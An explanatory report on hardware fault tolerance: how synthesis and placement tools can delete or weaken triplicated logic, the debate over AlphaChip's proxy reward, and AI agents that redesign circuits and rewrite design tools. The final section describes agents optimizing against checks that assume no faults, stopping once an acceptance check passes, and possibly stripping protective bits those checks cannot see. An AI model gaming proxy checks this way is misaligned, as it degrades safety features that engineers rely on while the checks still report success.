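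In a triplicated circuit, the first gate of each copy has the same inputs, so the program merges the three gates. The second gates now all receive their input from the one remaining gate, so it can merge them too. It can continue this way until only one copy feeds the voter. The voter's three inputs are then the same signal x, and xx + xx + xx equals x, so a tool that simplifies the formula can replace the voter with a wire, leaving a single circuit whose chance of failure is back to 1%.

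Triplicating the voters as well doesn't prevent this. Three voters that compare the same three signals are also identical cells with identical inputs. Once the program merges them, everything they feed has the same inputs too, and the merging can continue around the loop.

Merging duplicates is normally useful, since most of them are accidental. For example, two engineers may each have written a block that adds the same two numbers. Whether duplicates get merged depends on the tool and its settings. In AMD's Vivado software, one kind of merging happens during logic optimization only if the engineer selects an option for it, according to AMD's *EQUIVALENT_DRIVER_OPT* (2025). A tool also can't merge copies that it can't show to be identical. If each copy has its own input pins, the tool can't rule out that the pins will sometimes carry different values.

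Engineers who build radiation-tolerant chips expect this problem. *Single Event Effects mitigation with TMRG tool* (Kulis, 2017) comes from CERN, where particle accelerators expose electronics to intense radiation, and describes software that triplicates a design automatically. Kulis warns that synthesis would otherwise remove the redundancy, so the software also writes constraints to prevent it. In *Improving the Effectiveness of TMR Designs on FPGAs with SEU-Aware Incremental Placement*, Cannon, Keller and Wirthlin avoid the problem by waiting until synthesis has finished and then triplicating the netlist, the list of gates and connections it produces.

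### What equivalence checking misses

Companies use equivalence checking to confirm that a synthesis tool has preserved a circuit's function. This means proving that the original and synthesized circuits give the same outputs for the same inputs when nothing is faulty. The checker searches for an input that makes the outputs differ, and the circuits are equivalent if it proves that none exists. For a circuit with 64 inputs, the proof covers about 18 quintillion input combinations, far too many to test one by one.

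The merged circuit passes because, without errors, a voter's three inputs are equal and its output is the same value, so adding or removing voters doesn't change what the circuit does. Bernardi, Cetin and Diessel (2018) use the same fact in *Correct high level synthesis of triple modular redundant user circuits for FPGAs* to argue that their triplication tool is correct.

Many checkers compare circuits register by register, so they have to match three registers on one side to a single register on the other. A checker can accept this match once it has confirmed that the three registers always hold the same value, which they do when there are no faults.

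Suppose the correct value is 1 and a particle flips one copy to 0. The original circuit votes on 0, 1 and 1, and outputs 1. The merged circuit has only the flipped value, so it outputs 0. The checker never compares this case because it assumes that there are no faults. Its proof is valid under that assumption, but detecting the loss would require checking a property that covers faults. The checker also misses the deletion of the term bc because it compares only final values, not the output during the transition between them.

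### "Keep" and "don't touch"

To prevent deletions, engineers mark parts of the design. In Vivado, the two main markings are KEEP and DONT_TOUCH. AMD's *KEEP* gives the example of a signal that runs from one AND gate to another. The software would normally put both gates into one larger cell, and the signal would disappear, but KEEP prevents this.

However, KEEP doesn't apply after synthesis, so the programs that place the cells on the chip and route the wires between them may simplify the logic again. AMD's *DONT_TOUCH* (2025) recommends DONT_TOUCH instead because Vivado passes that marking on to placement and routing.

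The difference affected OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip. Attackers can try to make such a chip skip a check by causing a fault, for instance with a laser or a sudden change in voltage. OpenTitan's engineers had used KEEP on an FPGA version to protect countermeasures against these attacks. Vogel, in *[prim_xilinx] Replace KEEP with DONT_TOUCH attributes*, replaced the markings after finding in the manual that KEEP doesn't force placement and routing to preserve a signal. He doesn't report that the tools had removed any countermeasure, but KEEP gave weaker protection than the engineers needed.

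A marking can also fail if an engineer applies it to too few parts. In YosysHQ's code, *opt_merge* keeps two identical cells separate if both have a "keep" marking, but if only one has it, the program merges the unmarked cell into the marked one. An engineer who marks only one of three copies may therefore end up with one copy.

AMD explains that engineers often use a separate constraints file to override a DONT_TOUCH marking in the source code, so they can debug without editing the design. A reviewer who reads only the source code will see the marking but not the override. If nobody removes the override after debugging, the next version of the chip may lose its protection.

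Markings can also leave a chip larger or slower, since the tools can't simplify logic they have to preserve. In his slides *Digital synthesis for rad-hard components*, Kulis (2017) notes that the constraints for triplicated logic may affect optimization. An engineer who needs a smaller or faster chip may be tempted to remove the markings.

### Recovery states and alarms

Many controllers work as state machines, which are always in one of a fixed set of states. Suppose a traffic-light controller has three states and stores them as 00, 01 and 10. The pattern 11 is unused, but a flipped bit could produce it. A careful designer adds a rule that sends the controller from 11 to a safe state with all lights red.

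A synthesis tool may determine that no normal sequence of events leads to state 11. It can then discard the rule and choose whatever next state for 11 gives the smallest circuit. If that next state is 11 itself, a controller that a particle has pushed into 11 will stay there until someone resets it. Equivalence checking from the normal starting state would not reveal this, because 11 never occurs without a fault.

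Engineers can set a tool to preserve this logic. Shilankar and Vadicherla, in *Optimizing Functional Safety and High Reliability for FPGA-based Design*, list several options in Synplify, a synthesis tool made by their employer, Synopsys. One preserves unreachable states. Others send the state machine to its reset state or to a default state chosen by the designer. Another stores the states as patterns that differ from each other in at least three bits, so the circuit can correct a single flipped bit. For example, four states could be stored as 00000, 01011, 10101 and 11110, which takes five bits instead of two.

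Duplicated logic is vulnerable in the same way. Some designs calculate a result twice and raise an alarm if the two answers differ. This detects a fault without correcting it, and takes less space than three copies. But once a tool has merged the two calculations, the circuit is comparing a signal with itself. The alarm signal is then always 0, so the tool can delete the alarm as well.

The CERN software gives every voter an output that reports when the copies disagree. Kulis says that synthesis also removes this output if the designer doesn't use it. The voter still corrects errors, but operators get no warning that one copy has failed and that the next fault may be serious.

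### Three copies with a shared reset line

Deletion is fairly easy to detect if someone counts the copies. A case that was harder to detect occurred in the LEON2-FT, a processor designed to withstand radiation. Its designers had included three copies of each flip-flop, a cell that stores one bit, but a manufactured version failed in radiation tests.

*Triple Modular Redundancy verification via heuristic netlist analysis* (Beltrame, 2015) identified the likely cause. The copies were still there, but 351 triplicated flip-flops had common reset lines. A reset line sets a flip-flop to a fixed value, so a brief disturbance on a shared line could change several copies at once and defeat the vote. The tools that inserted the TMR had introduced the shared lines while optimizing the circuit. After the engineers corrected the netlist, further radiation tests showed no problems with the TMR.

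Beltrame's program, InFault, finds such errors before manufacture. For each flip-flop, it identifies the others that can influence it within one clock cycle. It then flips their bits one at a time, for every combination of values that can occur in normal operation. If a single flip changes the result, the vote isn't working. InFault also checks whether the three copies share a clock or reset line. To keep the calculation manageable, it splits large groups of gates into smaller ones, which sometimes produces false alarms but should not hide a real fault.

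To test InFault, Beltrame sabotaged 898 voters in one part of the processor so that they output 1 if any input was 1. Without faults, such a voter gives the same output as a proper one, so running the processor normally would not have revealed the change. InFault found all 898 and gave one false alarm. It checked the whole processor, about 571,000 gates, in about 25 minutes. Beltrame estimated that a conventional test, which simulates faults, would have taken 92 days for the largest part alone, without covering every case.

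InFault can prove only what is visible in a netlist, which doesn't say where the copies will be on the chip.

### Copies placed too close together

Placement programs, both conventional and learned, are usually designed to keep wires short. A voter is wired to each of the three copies, so shortening those wires moves the copies closer together, which conflicts with the goal of keeping them apart.

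In a custom chip described by Kulis, the software placed 80% of the triplicated registers less than 10 micrometres apart when it had no special constraints. A single particle can upset several neighbouring cells, so it might flip two copies of a register at once. The CERN tools therefore also enforce a minimum distance between copies.

On FPGAs, a single flipped bit in the configuration memory can disable more than one copy of a triplicated circuit. In theory, such a circuit should almost never fail if repair is very fast, because each fault affects one copy and is fixed before the next arrives. But an earlier experiment that Cannon and colleagues cite found only a 50-fold improvement for a triplicated processor, evidently because some single bits could disable multiple copies.

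Cannon and colleagues traced most of these bits to the clock wiring. In the chips they studied, a small area called a tile contains two groups of cells, and each group can have its own clock signal. The placement program sometimes put part of one copy in the first group and part of another copy in the second, so the clocks of both copies passed through the same block of switches.

In this block, configuration bits select a wire by its row and column. A particle that turns on an extra column can close several switches at once, and each may connect two wires that should be separate. A single wrong bit can therefore disturb the clocks of two copies, which may then both fail and outvote the one that still works.

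The team used a simple state machine for a weather station, repeated 256 times to fill more of the chip. After triplication, 2,471 of the 9,728 occupied tiles had an arrangement that could cause this failure. Most were probably harmless in practice, but the netlist did not show the problem.

The researchers wrote a program that corrects the layout after placement and before routing. It accepts a tile if it has only one clock, if both clocks belong to the same copy, or if the cells they drive feed different sets of voters. Otherwise it swaps one group of cells with a group in a nearby tile, after checking that the swap won't create the same problem there. The correction took about three minutes and left the logic unchanged.

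They then tested three versions of the circuit in two ways. In one test, they flipped random configuration bits one at a time, a method called fault injection. In the other, they exposed the chips to a neutron beam at Los Alamos National Laboratory and estimated how long each version would last in a high orbit.

| Version | Failures per faults injected | Improvement in fault injection | Failures in the beam | Estimated average time to failure in orbit |
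|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 29,436 of 2,193,073 | 1 | 314 | 249 days |
| Ordinary TMR | 43 of 2,351,568 | 734 times | 6 | 19,000 days |
| TMR with corrected placement | 3 of 2,396,265 | 10,721 times | 2 | 91,500 days |

Most of the 10,721-fold improvement comes from triple modular redundancy (TMR) itself. Correcting the placement made the circuit about 15 times as reliable as ordinary TMR in fault injection and about 5 times as reliable in the neutron beam. The benefit was smaller in the beam because neutrons can flip several bits at once, whereas the injection test flipped only one at a time. All of the corrected circuit's failures in the beam involved multiple bits.

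The factor of 5 is uncertain because it rests on 6 failures in the uncorrected version and 2 in the corrected one, which received 60% more neutrons. If the two versions were equally reliable, a result at least this favourable to the corrected one would occur about 4% of the time. Cannon and colleagues add that their estimates for orbit are probably too optimistic.

In a later paper, *Improving SRAM FPGA Radiation Reliability Through Low-Level TMR Implementation*, Cannon, Keller and Wirthlin extended the fault injection to four circuits. They found that a small part without a backup can undo much of the benefit of TMR. On average, circuits with triplicated voters were about 18,000 times as reliable as unprotected ones, while circuits with single voters were only 79 times as reliable.

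The same paper also covers tests of a stricter layout, which reserves each column of the chip for one copy. None of the faults injected into it, one bit at a time, caused a failure. But the software couldn't finish the wiring for two of the four circuits, and in the neutron beam this layout was only 1.4 times as good as ordinary TMR. A stronger beam may explain part of the difference. This layout was therefore not clearly the best under real radiation, though it did best in the single-bit tests.

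### Asking the tools for redundancy

Synthesis companies can reasonably reply that their tools preserve redundancy when engineers ask for it. Synplify can triplicate selected parts of a design, add the voters, keep the copies physically apart and inject faults into the running chip to test the result. Synopsys has certificates for Synplify under functional-safety standards. In some tools, engineers only need to turn on one setting to add redundancy. Microchip's *SYNTHESIS_ENABLE_TMR* describes one that triplicates the registers throughout a design but is off by default.

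This reply is largely right about deletion. An engineer who uses these options, or applies the right markings to every copy, can expect the copies to survive synthesis. It is harder to say how well the copies will protect the circuit. Shilankar and Vadicherla's slides list Synplify's features but give no measured failure rates. In tests by Cannon and colleagues, automatic triplication worked well but left some common-mode failures. In the LEON2-FT, the insertion tools introduced the fault.

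The number and placement of the voters also affect how well triplication protects a circuit. *On the Optimal Design of Triple Modular Redundancy Logic for SRAM-based FPGAs* (2007) compares four triplicated versions of the same digital filter with different voter arrangements. Between 0.98% and 4.03% of faults in the wiring caused an error at the output, depending on the version.

Kulis tells users that the CERN software is "not a single button solution" and that they have to know which parts need protection. If the designer gives it the wrong instructions, the software can produce a triplicated circuit that radiation can still disrupt.

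A designer therefore has to check that the final netlist still contains the copies and voters, look for any shared clock or reset lines, and then check the layout for copies that are too close together or share switches. Fault injection can test the result, preferably with faults in several bits at a time as well as in single bits. A radiation test may still reveal failures that fault injection missed. The designer has to repeat the netlist and layout checks whenever the tools run again, because even a small design change can make the placement program arrange the copies differently.

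## What has machine-learned chip placement shown?

Machine-learned placement programs position the large blocks of a chip, such as its memories. In published tests, the scores that guide these programs have often predicted the finished chip's speed poorly. None of the main studies reports such a program removing a safety feature. The programs only set positions, so they can't delete a backup memory, but they could put it too close to the original.

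Google's AlphaChip is the best-known machine-learning program for chip placement. Since 2021, researchers have argued about its performance rather than safety: whether its layouts are better than those of people and older software, how much computing it needs, and whether outsiders can reproduce the results.

### How AlphaChip places macros

AlphaChip divides the chip's area into a grid and places the large blocks, called macros, one at a time, usually starting with the largest. At each step, it can choose only positions that are valid for the current macro (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *BBOPlace-Bench*). AlphaChip groups the chip's small logic cells, which can number in the millions, into clusters. Once the macros are in place, an older method positions the clusters by treating their connections as springs.

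Only then does the program receive a reward, which is the negative of this cost:

wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2025) used these weights, partly on the advice of Google engineers. To estimate wire length, the software finds the smallest rectangle that contains each group of points that have to be connected, and adds its width to its height. If the points are at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), the estimate is 3 + 4 = 7. Density measures how crowded the grid cells are, and congestion compares the wires likely to pass through an area with the room for them.

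One version of the open-source processor Ariane, often used as a test, has 133 macros. The program therefore makes 133 choices before it gets a single score, and that score doesn't show which choices were good. Google's researchers reduce this difficulty by pre-training the program on other chip designs.

### What the reward leaves out

The reward covers only a few of the requirements for a working chip. Other software and checks have to take care of the rest.

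| Requirement | In AlphaChip's reward? | Where else engineers can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Short wires with enough room | Yes, as estimates | Routing, which determines the actual wires |
| No overlapping macros | No, but the program can choose only valid positions | Legalization, which shifts macros to permitted positions |
| Signals that arrive on time | No | Timing analysis and later optimization |
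| Enough power in every part of the chip | No | Power-grid design and voltage checks |
| Wires that last for years | No | Sign-off, if it includes a check for wear |
| Distance between redundant copies | No | Only a rule that the engineers add |

Sign-off is the final set of checks that a layout must pass before manufacture, and it includes timing analysis. If a signal has 1,300 picoseconds between two clock ticks and needs 1,200, the remaining 100 are its slack, a safety margin that Thompson's tone discriminator lacked. AlphaChip's reward does not penalize using up slack, but timing analysis will show the loss before anyone makes the chip.

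The last row of the table is different because standard checks don't distinguish backups from other blocks. Suppose two copies of a memory each connect by 100 wires to a circuit that compares them. Moving each copy 1 millimetre closer to that circuit saves about 200 millimetres of wire, so the reward improves. The density term penalizes crowding, but it counts a backup like any other block. Conventional placement programs also tend to pull copies together, as happened with Kulis's triplicated registers.

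A macro placer has less influence on the small triplicated registers used to protect against radiation, because those are logic cells and other software determines their final positions.

### Google's claims and the first critiques

Google researchers reported in *Nature* in June 2021 that their method took under six hours to produce chip layouts at least as good as those of human engineers in power, speed and area. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) add in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Google has used the method's layouts in production. Three generations of the company's AI chips, called TPUs, contain 10, 15 and 25 of these layouts, and its Axion processor contains 7.

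They also describe a 2020 comparison in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced each one. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with ties on the remaining blocks. Licences for commercial software usually forbid public comparisons, so outsiders can't check this result.

Google's use of the layouts in production chips is good evidence that they passed its own checks. Goldie and colleagues say that winning the trust of the TPU team took a long time, because the team needed a reliable product and had to avoid unnecessary risks. But they give no failure rates for the finished chips, which would also depend on the tools Google used after AlphaChip in the design process.

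Markov (2023) argues in *The False Dawn* that the *Nature* paper didn't support its claims. The *Nature* paper reported better timing, although the reward included no timing analysis and other tools optimized timing later. It gave results for only five blocks, too few for such a noisy measure. Its six-hour figure also left out pre-training, which Goldie and colleagues say took 48 hours.

Markov considers the method outdated in some respects. A program that places macros one at a time can't move the ones it has already placed, while older methods can swap macros or move many at once. Restricting macros to a coarse grid can also lengthen the wires. Markov reproduces an example from another critical study in which the learned layout of a public test circuit had about 60% more wire than one from RePlAce, an academic placement program.

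Cheng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego had meanwhile tested the method on public designs. In their first paper, from 2023, commercial software and simulated annealing generally did better. Simulated annealing is a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one, to avoid getting stuck on a layout that small changes can't improve.

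Many people in the dispute have a stake in it. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean helped develop AlphaChip. Markov works for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and Cheng and Kahng helped write RePlAce. Markov repeats allegations of fraud from court documents. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct and report that *Nature* investigated the paper and upheld it.

### The authors' reply and the new tests

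Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego team had not tested the method as published. They objected mainly to the lack of pre-training, which they compared to testing a Go program that had not been trained on any games. In their own experiments on Ariane, a program without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained one reached in 6.

Cheng and colleagues then repeated and extended their tests in *An Updated Assessment*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. It deals with most of the objections:

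| Objection to the 2023 tests | Revised tests |
|---|---|
| No pre-training | Used the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024 |
| 26 processes collecting experience, against Google's 512 | Used 256, with more time for training |
| 8 graphics processors, against Google's 16 | Still used 8, which Google researchers had recommended in another paper |
| Training stopped too early | Doubled the limit from 200 to 400 rounds |
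| Only older 45 and 12 nanometre technologies | Added 7 nanometre designs |

The team also improved simulated annealing. It ran 80 searches at once and periodically replaced the weaker layouts with copies of the best eight.

The comparison covered three designs, each in three technologies. Annealing achieved the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases and AlphaChip in the other three. Annealing also produced shorter wires than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven cases, but AlphaChip had less total delay in more than half of them. On the two larger designs, human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of the six cases.

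AlphaChip needed much more computing than annealing or a commercial program from Cadence. For one version of BlackParrot, a processor design with 220 macros, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing used 900, and the Cadence program used fewer than 3. These figures count one graphics processor as ten ordinary processors.

Pre-training helped on the largest design, which had 532 macros. Training failed in every attempt without it but succeeded with Google's pre-trained model. Annealing still found a better layout in far less time.

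The new tests resolve most of the specific complaints about the old ones. They don't disprove Google's claim to have beaten its own engineers on TPU blocks, because nobody outside the company can test those blocks. But as of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* results by outsiders.

They also found that AlphaChip can give different results with the same design, machine and settings. In one case, training succeeded in one run and failed in another. A company that runs such a program again can't assume it will get the layout it already checked, so it has to repeat the checks.

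### How well the proxy predicts timing

The BlackParrot results in the 45 nanometre technology show how misleading the proxy can be. The table lists the best proxy cost first. Total lateness is how late signals arrive, summed over all the paths that miss their deadline.

| Method | Proxy cost | Slowest signal late by | Total lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 230 picoseconds | 3,013 nanoseconds |
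| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 230 picoseconds | 1,487 nanoseconds |
| Cadence's commercial program | 1.024 | 144 picoseconds | 356 nanoseconds |
| AlphaChip, not pre-trained | 1.057 | 205 picoseconds | 1,203 nanoseconds |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 191 picoseconds | 868 nanoseconds |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 97 picoseconds | 322 nanoseconds |

The human layout had the worst proxy cost but the best timing, and the annealing layout had the reverse. The design's target was 1,300 picoseconds between clock ticks. If engineers slowed the clock until every signal arrived on time, the human layout would run about 10% faster than the annealing one.

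This is an extreme case. In the 7 nanometre version of BlackParrot, annealing again had the best proxy cost, but its timing was also much better than AlphaChip's. Still, the table shows that the problem isn't specific to machine learning, because annealing doesn't learn from other chips and it went wrong here by minimizing the same proxy.

One reason is that total wire length counts every wire equally, while a few slow paths often determine a chip's speed. Suppose moving a macro shortens 100 wires by 10 micrometres each and lengthens one by 500. The total falls by 500 micrometres, but if the lengthened wire is on the slowest path, the chip gets slower.

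Cheng and colleagues also ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, all with fairly good proxy costs, once by proxy cost and once by final results. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of layouts, 0 if they agree on half the pairs and −1 if they disagree on every pair.

| Final result | Kendall's coefficient | Pairs ranked the same way |
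|---|---|---|
| Actual wire length | 0.40 | about 70% |
| Power | 0.32 | about 66% |
| Total lateness | 0.09 | about 55% |
| Lateness of the slowest signal | 0.05 | about 53% |

For timing, choosing the layout with the better proxy cost was therefore little better than tossing a coin.

Goldie and colleagues had objected to an earlier version of this test because it left out layouts with high proxy costs and used only one old technology. They also argue that machine learning often relies on weakly correlated proxies, such as next-word prediction in language models. The objection about omitted layouts has some merit, since a proxy that can't rank good layouts may still help reject bad ones. But a search soon discards the bad layouts and must then choose among good ones.

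Some of the team's other results are more favourable to the proxy. In nine repeated AlphaChip runs on the same design, the layout with the lower proxy cost also had less total lateness in 31 of 36 pairs. In ten annealing runs, the two measures agreed on 29 of 45 pairs. These samples are small, but they suggest that the correlation depends a lot on which layouts are compared. Even among the nine AlphaChip runs, total lateness ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds, while the proxy cost varied by only about 3%.

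### Six AI programs on 20 circuits

In *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested six AI placement programs on 20 circuits, including general processors, graphics processors and AI chips. They measured the power, performance and area of the finished designs instead of relying on early estimates, and found the results unsatisfactory.

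*PPAPlace* (Chen and Han, 2026) gives more detail on this benchmark. Each layout went through the rest of the design process in OpenROAD, a free set of chip design tools. All six AI programs did worse than OpenROAD's own macro placer. The correlation between the macros' estimated wire length and the slack of the slowest signal was −0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in slack.

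Wang and colleagues say that AI programs often don't account for regularity and data flow. A regular layout might line up similar memories in rows, which keeps the remaining space in one piece. Accounting for data flow means placing blocks along the path of the data, so that a result doesn't have to cross the chip and come back. OpenROAD's macro placer uses information about data flow and how the designers organized the circuit. Wire length reflects these qualities only partly, so a program that minimizes it can produce a layout that lacks them.

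Researchers still disagree about how well wire length predicts a chip's performance. Xue and colleagues say it is closely correlated with timing and power, while Chen and Han call it essentially uninformative for timing. Both could be right about different sets of layouts. A layout that scatters connected blocks across the chip will probably be slow, but among sensible layouts, a slightly shorter total wire length may not indicate a faster chip.

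### Scores from later design stages

To find a better score, Chen and Han studied how early in the design process they could predict the final timing. They made 20 layouts of each of ten circuits by changing the settings of OpenROAD's macro placer. They ran all 200 layouts through the full process and recorded the timing at each stage. A rank correlation of 1 between the timing at a stage and the final timing means that both put the layouts in the same order.

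| Source of the score | Average rank correlation with final timing | Average time per layout |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated wire length | −0.03 | under 1 minute |
| Timing before clock wiring | 0.05 | about 5 minutes |
| Timing after clock wiring | 0.38 | about 8 minutes |
| Timing after global routing | 0.86 | 12 minutes |
| Timing after detailed routing | 1 (the final result) | 3.7 hours |

Global routing determines roughly where each wire will go, including detours around crowded areas. After clock wiring, the correlation was still negative for two of the ten circuits, but after global routing it was at least 0.78 for all ten. This improvement fits Markov's earlier explanation that the detours help determine which paths become slow.

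A search that scores 10,000 layouts would take 37,000 hours with the full process and 2,000 with global routing. Chen and Han cut the computing time further by training a neural network to predict the results of global routing from the positions of the macros and logic cells. The network can also estimate how moving each cell would change the timing, so a placement program can use it to adjust the layout directly.

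On five circuits that the network had not seen in training, the lateness of the slowest signal fell by an average of 22% and total lateness by 51%, compared with OpenROAD's macro placer. Power consumption did not get worse. The earlier AI programs had all done worse than OpenROAD's placer.

The network is still a proxy. Its Kendall coefficient was 0.31, so it ranked about two-thirds of pairs correctly. A network of the same design trained on data from before routing had a coefficient of only 0.13. As in the wing experiments, a search could move toward layouts that the network scores too favourably, so an engineer should run the full process on the chosen layout.

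### Keeping several layouts

*DiversePlace* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that keeps wire length as the main score but returns several different layouts instead of one. Engineers can then evaluate the layouts with tools used later in the design process and choose the best.

The program first finds a good layout and a group of others whose wire length is almost as short. It then gives a bonus to new layouts that differ from this group, but only if their wire length is also close to the best. Without this condition, it could collect the bonus for layouts that were merely strange. The difference between two layouts is:

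the sum over all macros of (share of total macro area) × (distance moved ÷ length of the macro's diagonal)

For example, a macro that measures 3 by 4 units has a diagonal of 5, so moving it 10 units counts as 2 before the program weights it by area. Large macros count for more because their positions have a greater effect on the rest of the layout. The novelty bonus also has an upper limit.

On one test circuit, Zhou and colleagues found that the layout with the shortest wires was not always the least congested. A varied set of layouts therefore improves the chance that at least one has both short wires and low congestion. It could in principle help with safety too, since an engineer might find a layout in the set that keeps two backup memories apart. But this would be luck, because the program gets no reward for separating them.

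A program could also learn from expert layouts. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) draws on research into inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward from examples of good work. Such a program might learn unwritten rules about regularity or separation, provided the experts followed them consistently in the examples.

### Voltage drop, wear and heat

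A layout can also affect a chip's reliability. Voltage drops as current flows through the thin wires of the power grid. If several blocks that draw a lot of power are close together and far from a supply point, the voltage there may fall too low for the circuits to work correctly. The blocks also heat each other.

Heat and current gradually wear out the wires, because moving electrons push metal atoms out of place. Engineers call this electromigration. A standard formula, Black's equation, makes a wire's average life proportional to:

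j⁻ⁿ × e^(E/kT)

Here j is the current per unit of cross-section, T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and n and E depend on the material. If n is 2, doubling j cuts the wire's life to a quarter. With E at 0.9 electronvolts, a common value for copper, warming the wire from 85 to 95 °C cuts its life by more than half.

AlphaChip's reward doesn't measure heat or voltage stability. Its density term measures how much area the blocks cover but not how much power they use, so two layouts with the same density can have different hot spots. Google's software assumes the power grid will take up 18% of the wiring tracks, which leaves room for the grid but doesn't show whether it can keep the voltage steady.

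The comparisons described above don't settle the question either. Cheng and colleagues measured wire length, area, power and timing, and counted violations of the manufacturer's geometric rules. Chen and Han's network predicts timing, power and area. Total power affects heat, but one corner of a chip can get hotter while the total stays the same.

The learned layouts followed the geometric rules as well as the others did. After routing, all designs met the rules except one 7 nanometre design, which had fewer than 200 spacing violations with every placement method. AlphaChip's reward does not include these rules, but the routing software enforced them regardless of which program had placed the macros.

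These studies show a mismatch between a proxy and performance, but not whether learned placement makes chips less reliable. To find out, researchers could take a design with duplicated memories or processor cores, place it with learned and conventional programs, and compare the distance between the copies, the lowest voltage and the highest temperature. They would need to repeat the comparison with a minimum distance required between the copies, since a company that relies on them would normally set one.

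## What changes when AI agents redesign hardware over many rounds?

A macro placer can move a backup memory but can't delete it. An AI agent that edits the design files can do either, and some agents now also rewrite the software that lays out the chip. They can work through dozens of rounds without anyone approving each change.

There appears to be no published test of whether protective circuits survive repeated redesign by AI agents. The closest evidence comes from a cryptographic design that passed its tests with protections missing and from software, where repeated edits by language models often weakened security. Agents have one advantage over older optimizers in that they can read an engineer's reasons for including a part.

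### The design loop

Engineers usually describe a digital circuit in a language such as Verilog, at a level of detail called register-transfer level (RTL). *ARES* (2026) presents the basic loop for improving this code, in which an agent edits it, runs synthesis, reads the resulting power, performance and area (PPA), and repeats.

At NVIDIA, Yu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution*, built a more general version called HORIZON. It works like this:

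1. An engineer writes a text file with the goal, some background knowledge and the conditions for accepting a design.
2. An agent turns the file into a set of instructions, a program that evaluates designs and an acceptance rule.
3. The agent edits the circuit in a separate copy of the project.
4. The evaluation program compiles and simulates the new version.
5. If the version meets the acceptance rule, the system saves it. If not, the agent reads the error logs and tries again.

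The engineer does only the first step. On 12 sets of benchmark tasks, HORIZON solved 48% of the tasks after one round and eventually solved all but one, which had a faulty test. The slowest set took 82 rounds.

The agent stops when a design meets the acceptance rule, even if something else might need work. In one set of tasks, it wrote test inputs for existing circuits and stopped improving the inputs once they passed the benchmark's check. At that point they exercised an average of 97.9% of each circuit. Protective logic rarely runs in normal operation, so it could easily be in the part that such tests miss.

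HORIZON's experiments measured correctness but not power, performance or area. *POET* (Ping, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that optimizes circuits for power. A simulator records the original circuit's outputs, and each new version has to reproduce them. Across 40 designs, every optimized version behaved correctly, and POET achieved the lowest power on all 40.

This method prevents mistakes a language model might make if it wrote the expected answers itself. But a comparison run without introducing faults would accept one copy of a circuit in place of three, just as equivalence checking would.

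### AlphaEvolve's change to a Google chip

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced an agent that has changed a commercial chip design. Google's Gemini models propose code, automatic evaluators score it, and an evolutionary algorithm chooses which versions to develop further. AlphaEvolve proposed a Verilog rewrite that removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for multiplying matrices in Google's TPUs, a circuit that engineers had already optimized heavily.

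Google required verification that the rewrite still worked correctly, and TPU designers also checked it. The company then included it in an upcoming TPU. The saving was modest, since the synthesis tools Google runs later in the process had found it independently.

"Unnecessary" here means that the circuit can calculate the right answer without those bits, which is also true of some protective bits. For example, a circuit might store an eight-bit number with a ninth bit, called a parity bit, that makes the total number of 1s even. If a particle flips any one bit, the total becomes odd and the circuit can raise an alarm. A version without the parity bit or the alarm would still pass a check that assumes no faults. Nothing suggests that Google removed such a bit, and its designers would probably have recognized one.

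A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company regularly uses the agent to design its next TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, called one of its circuits "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google put it directly into the chip. People may find a counterintuitive circuit harder to review, so its safety depends more on the automatic checks.

### Agents that rewrite the design tools

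Wu, Jafri and colleagues (2026), in *VPR-Evolve*, had agents rewrite VPR, an open-source program that places and routes circuits on FPGAs. One agent proposes a change to VPR's source code. Another makes the change, rebuilds the program and runs it five times on the target circuit with different random starting points. A third keeps the change if the average score falls. The score is:

1000 − (0.5 × D + 0.2 × W + 0.3 × T)

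D, W and T are the percentage reductions in the delay of the slowest path, the wire length and the program's running time, all compared with the original VPR.

On five circuits, the rewritten programs cut delay by up to 9.8%, wire length by up to 18.1% and running time by up to 79.3%. The running time figure is misleading because the original program usually failed to route that circuit and stopped at a 50-minute limit. The same circuit had the largest overall gain, 27 points, and by the formula about 24 of those came from running time.

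In *GoalEvolve* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), agents similarly rewrite the OpenROAD code that resizes gates and restructures logic after placement. A "teacher" agent finds the result furthest from its target and suggests where to change the code, and four "student" agents try different changes in parallel. Across eight designs, total lateness fell by an average of 31%. Leakage power, which a chip uses even when idle, fell by 21%, and switching power fell by 9%.

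GoalEvolve's score penalizes a result only if it misses its target:

penalty = max(0, (result − target) / scale)

A result that is already better than its target can therefore get worse without penalty. On a circuit for compressing images, total lateness started at 48.8 nanoseconds, and the target allowed 53. In the final version, lateness rose to 51.2 nanoseconds and leakage power fell by 34%. The agents used up part of the margin between the original result and the target, much as a structural optimizer removes extra thickness that no constraint protects.

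The following table lists the checks that each team describes for a rewritten tool.

| | VPR-Evolve | GoalEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Must compile | Yes | Yes |
| Must finish a run on the target circuit | Yes, with complete routing | Yes, through global routing |
| How the system chooses a version | Best score | Closest to the targets |
| Code that agents may edit | Packing, placement and routing | Gate sizing and restructuring |
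| What stays fixed | Chip layout and number of wiring tracks | Placed circuit, timing constraints, technology data, routing and final evaluator |
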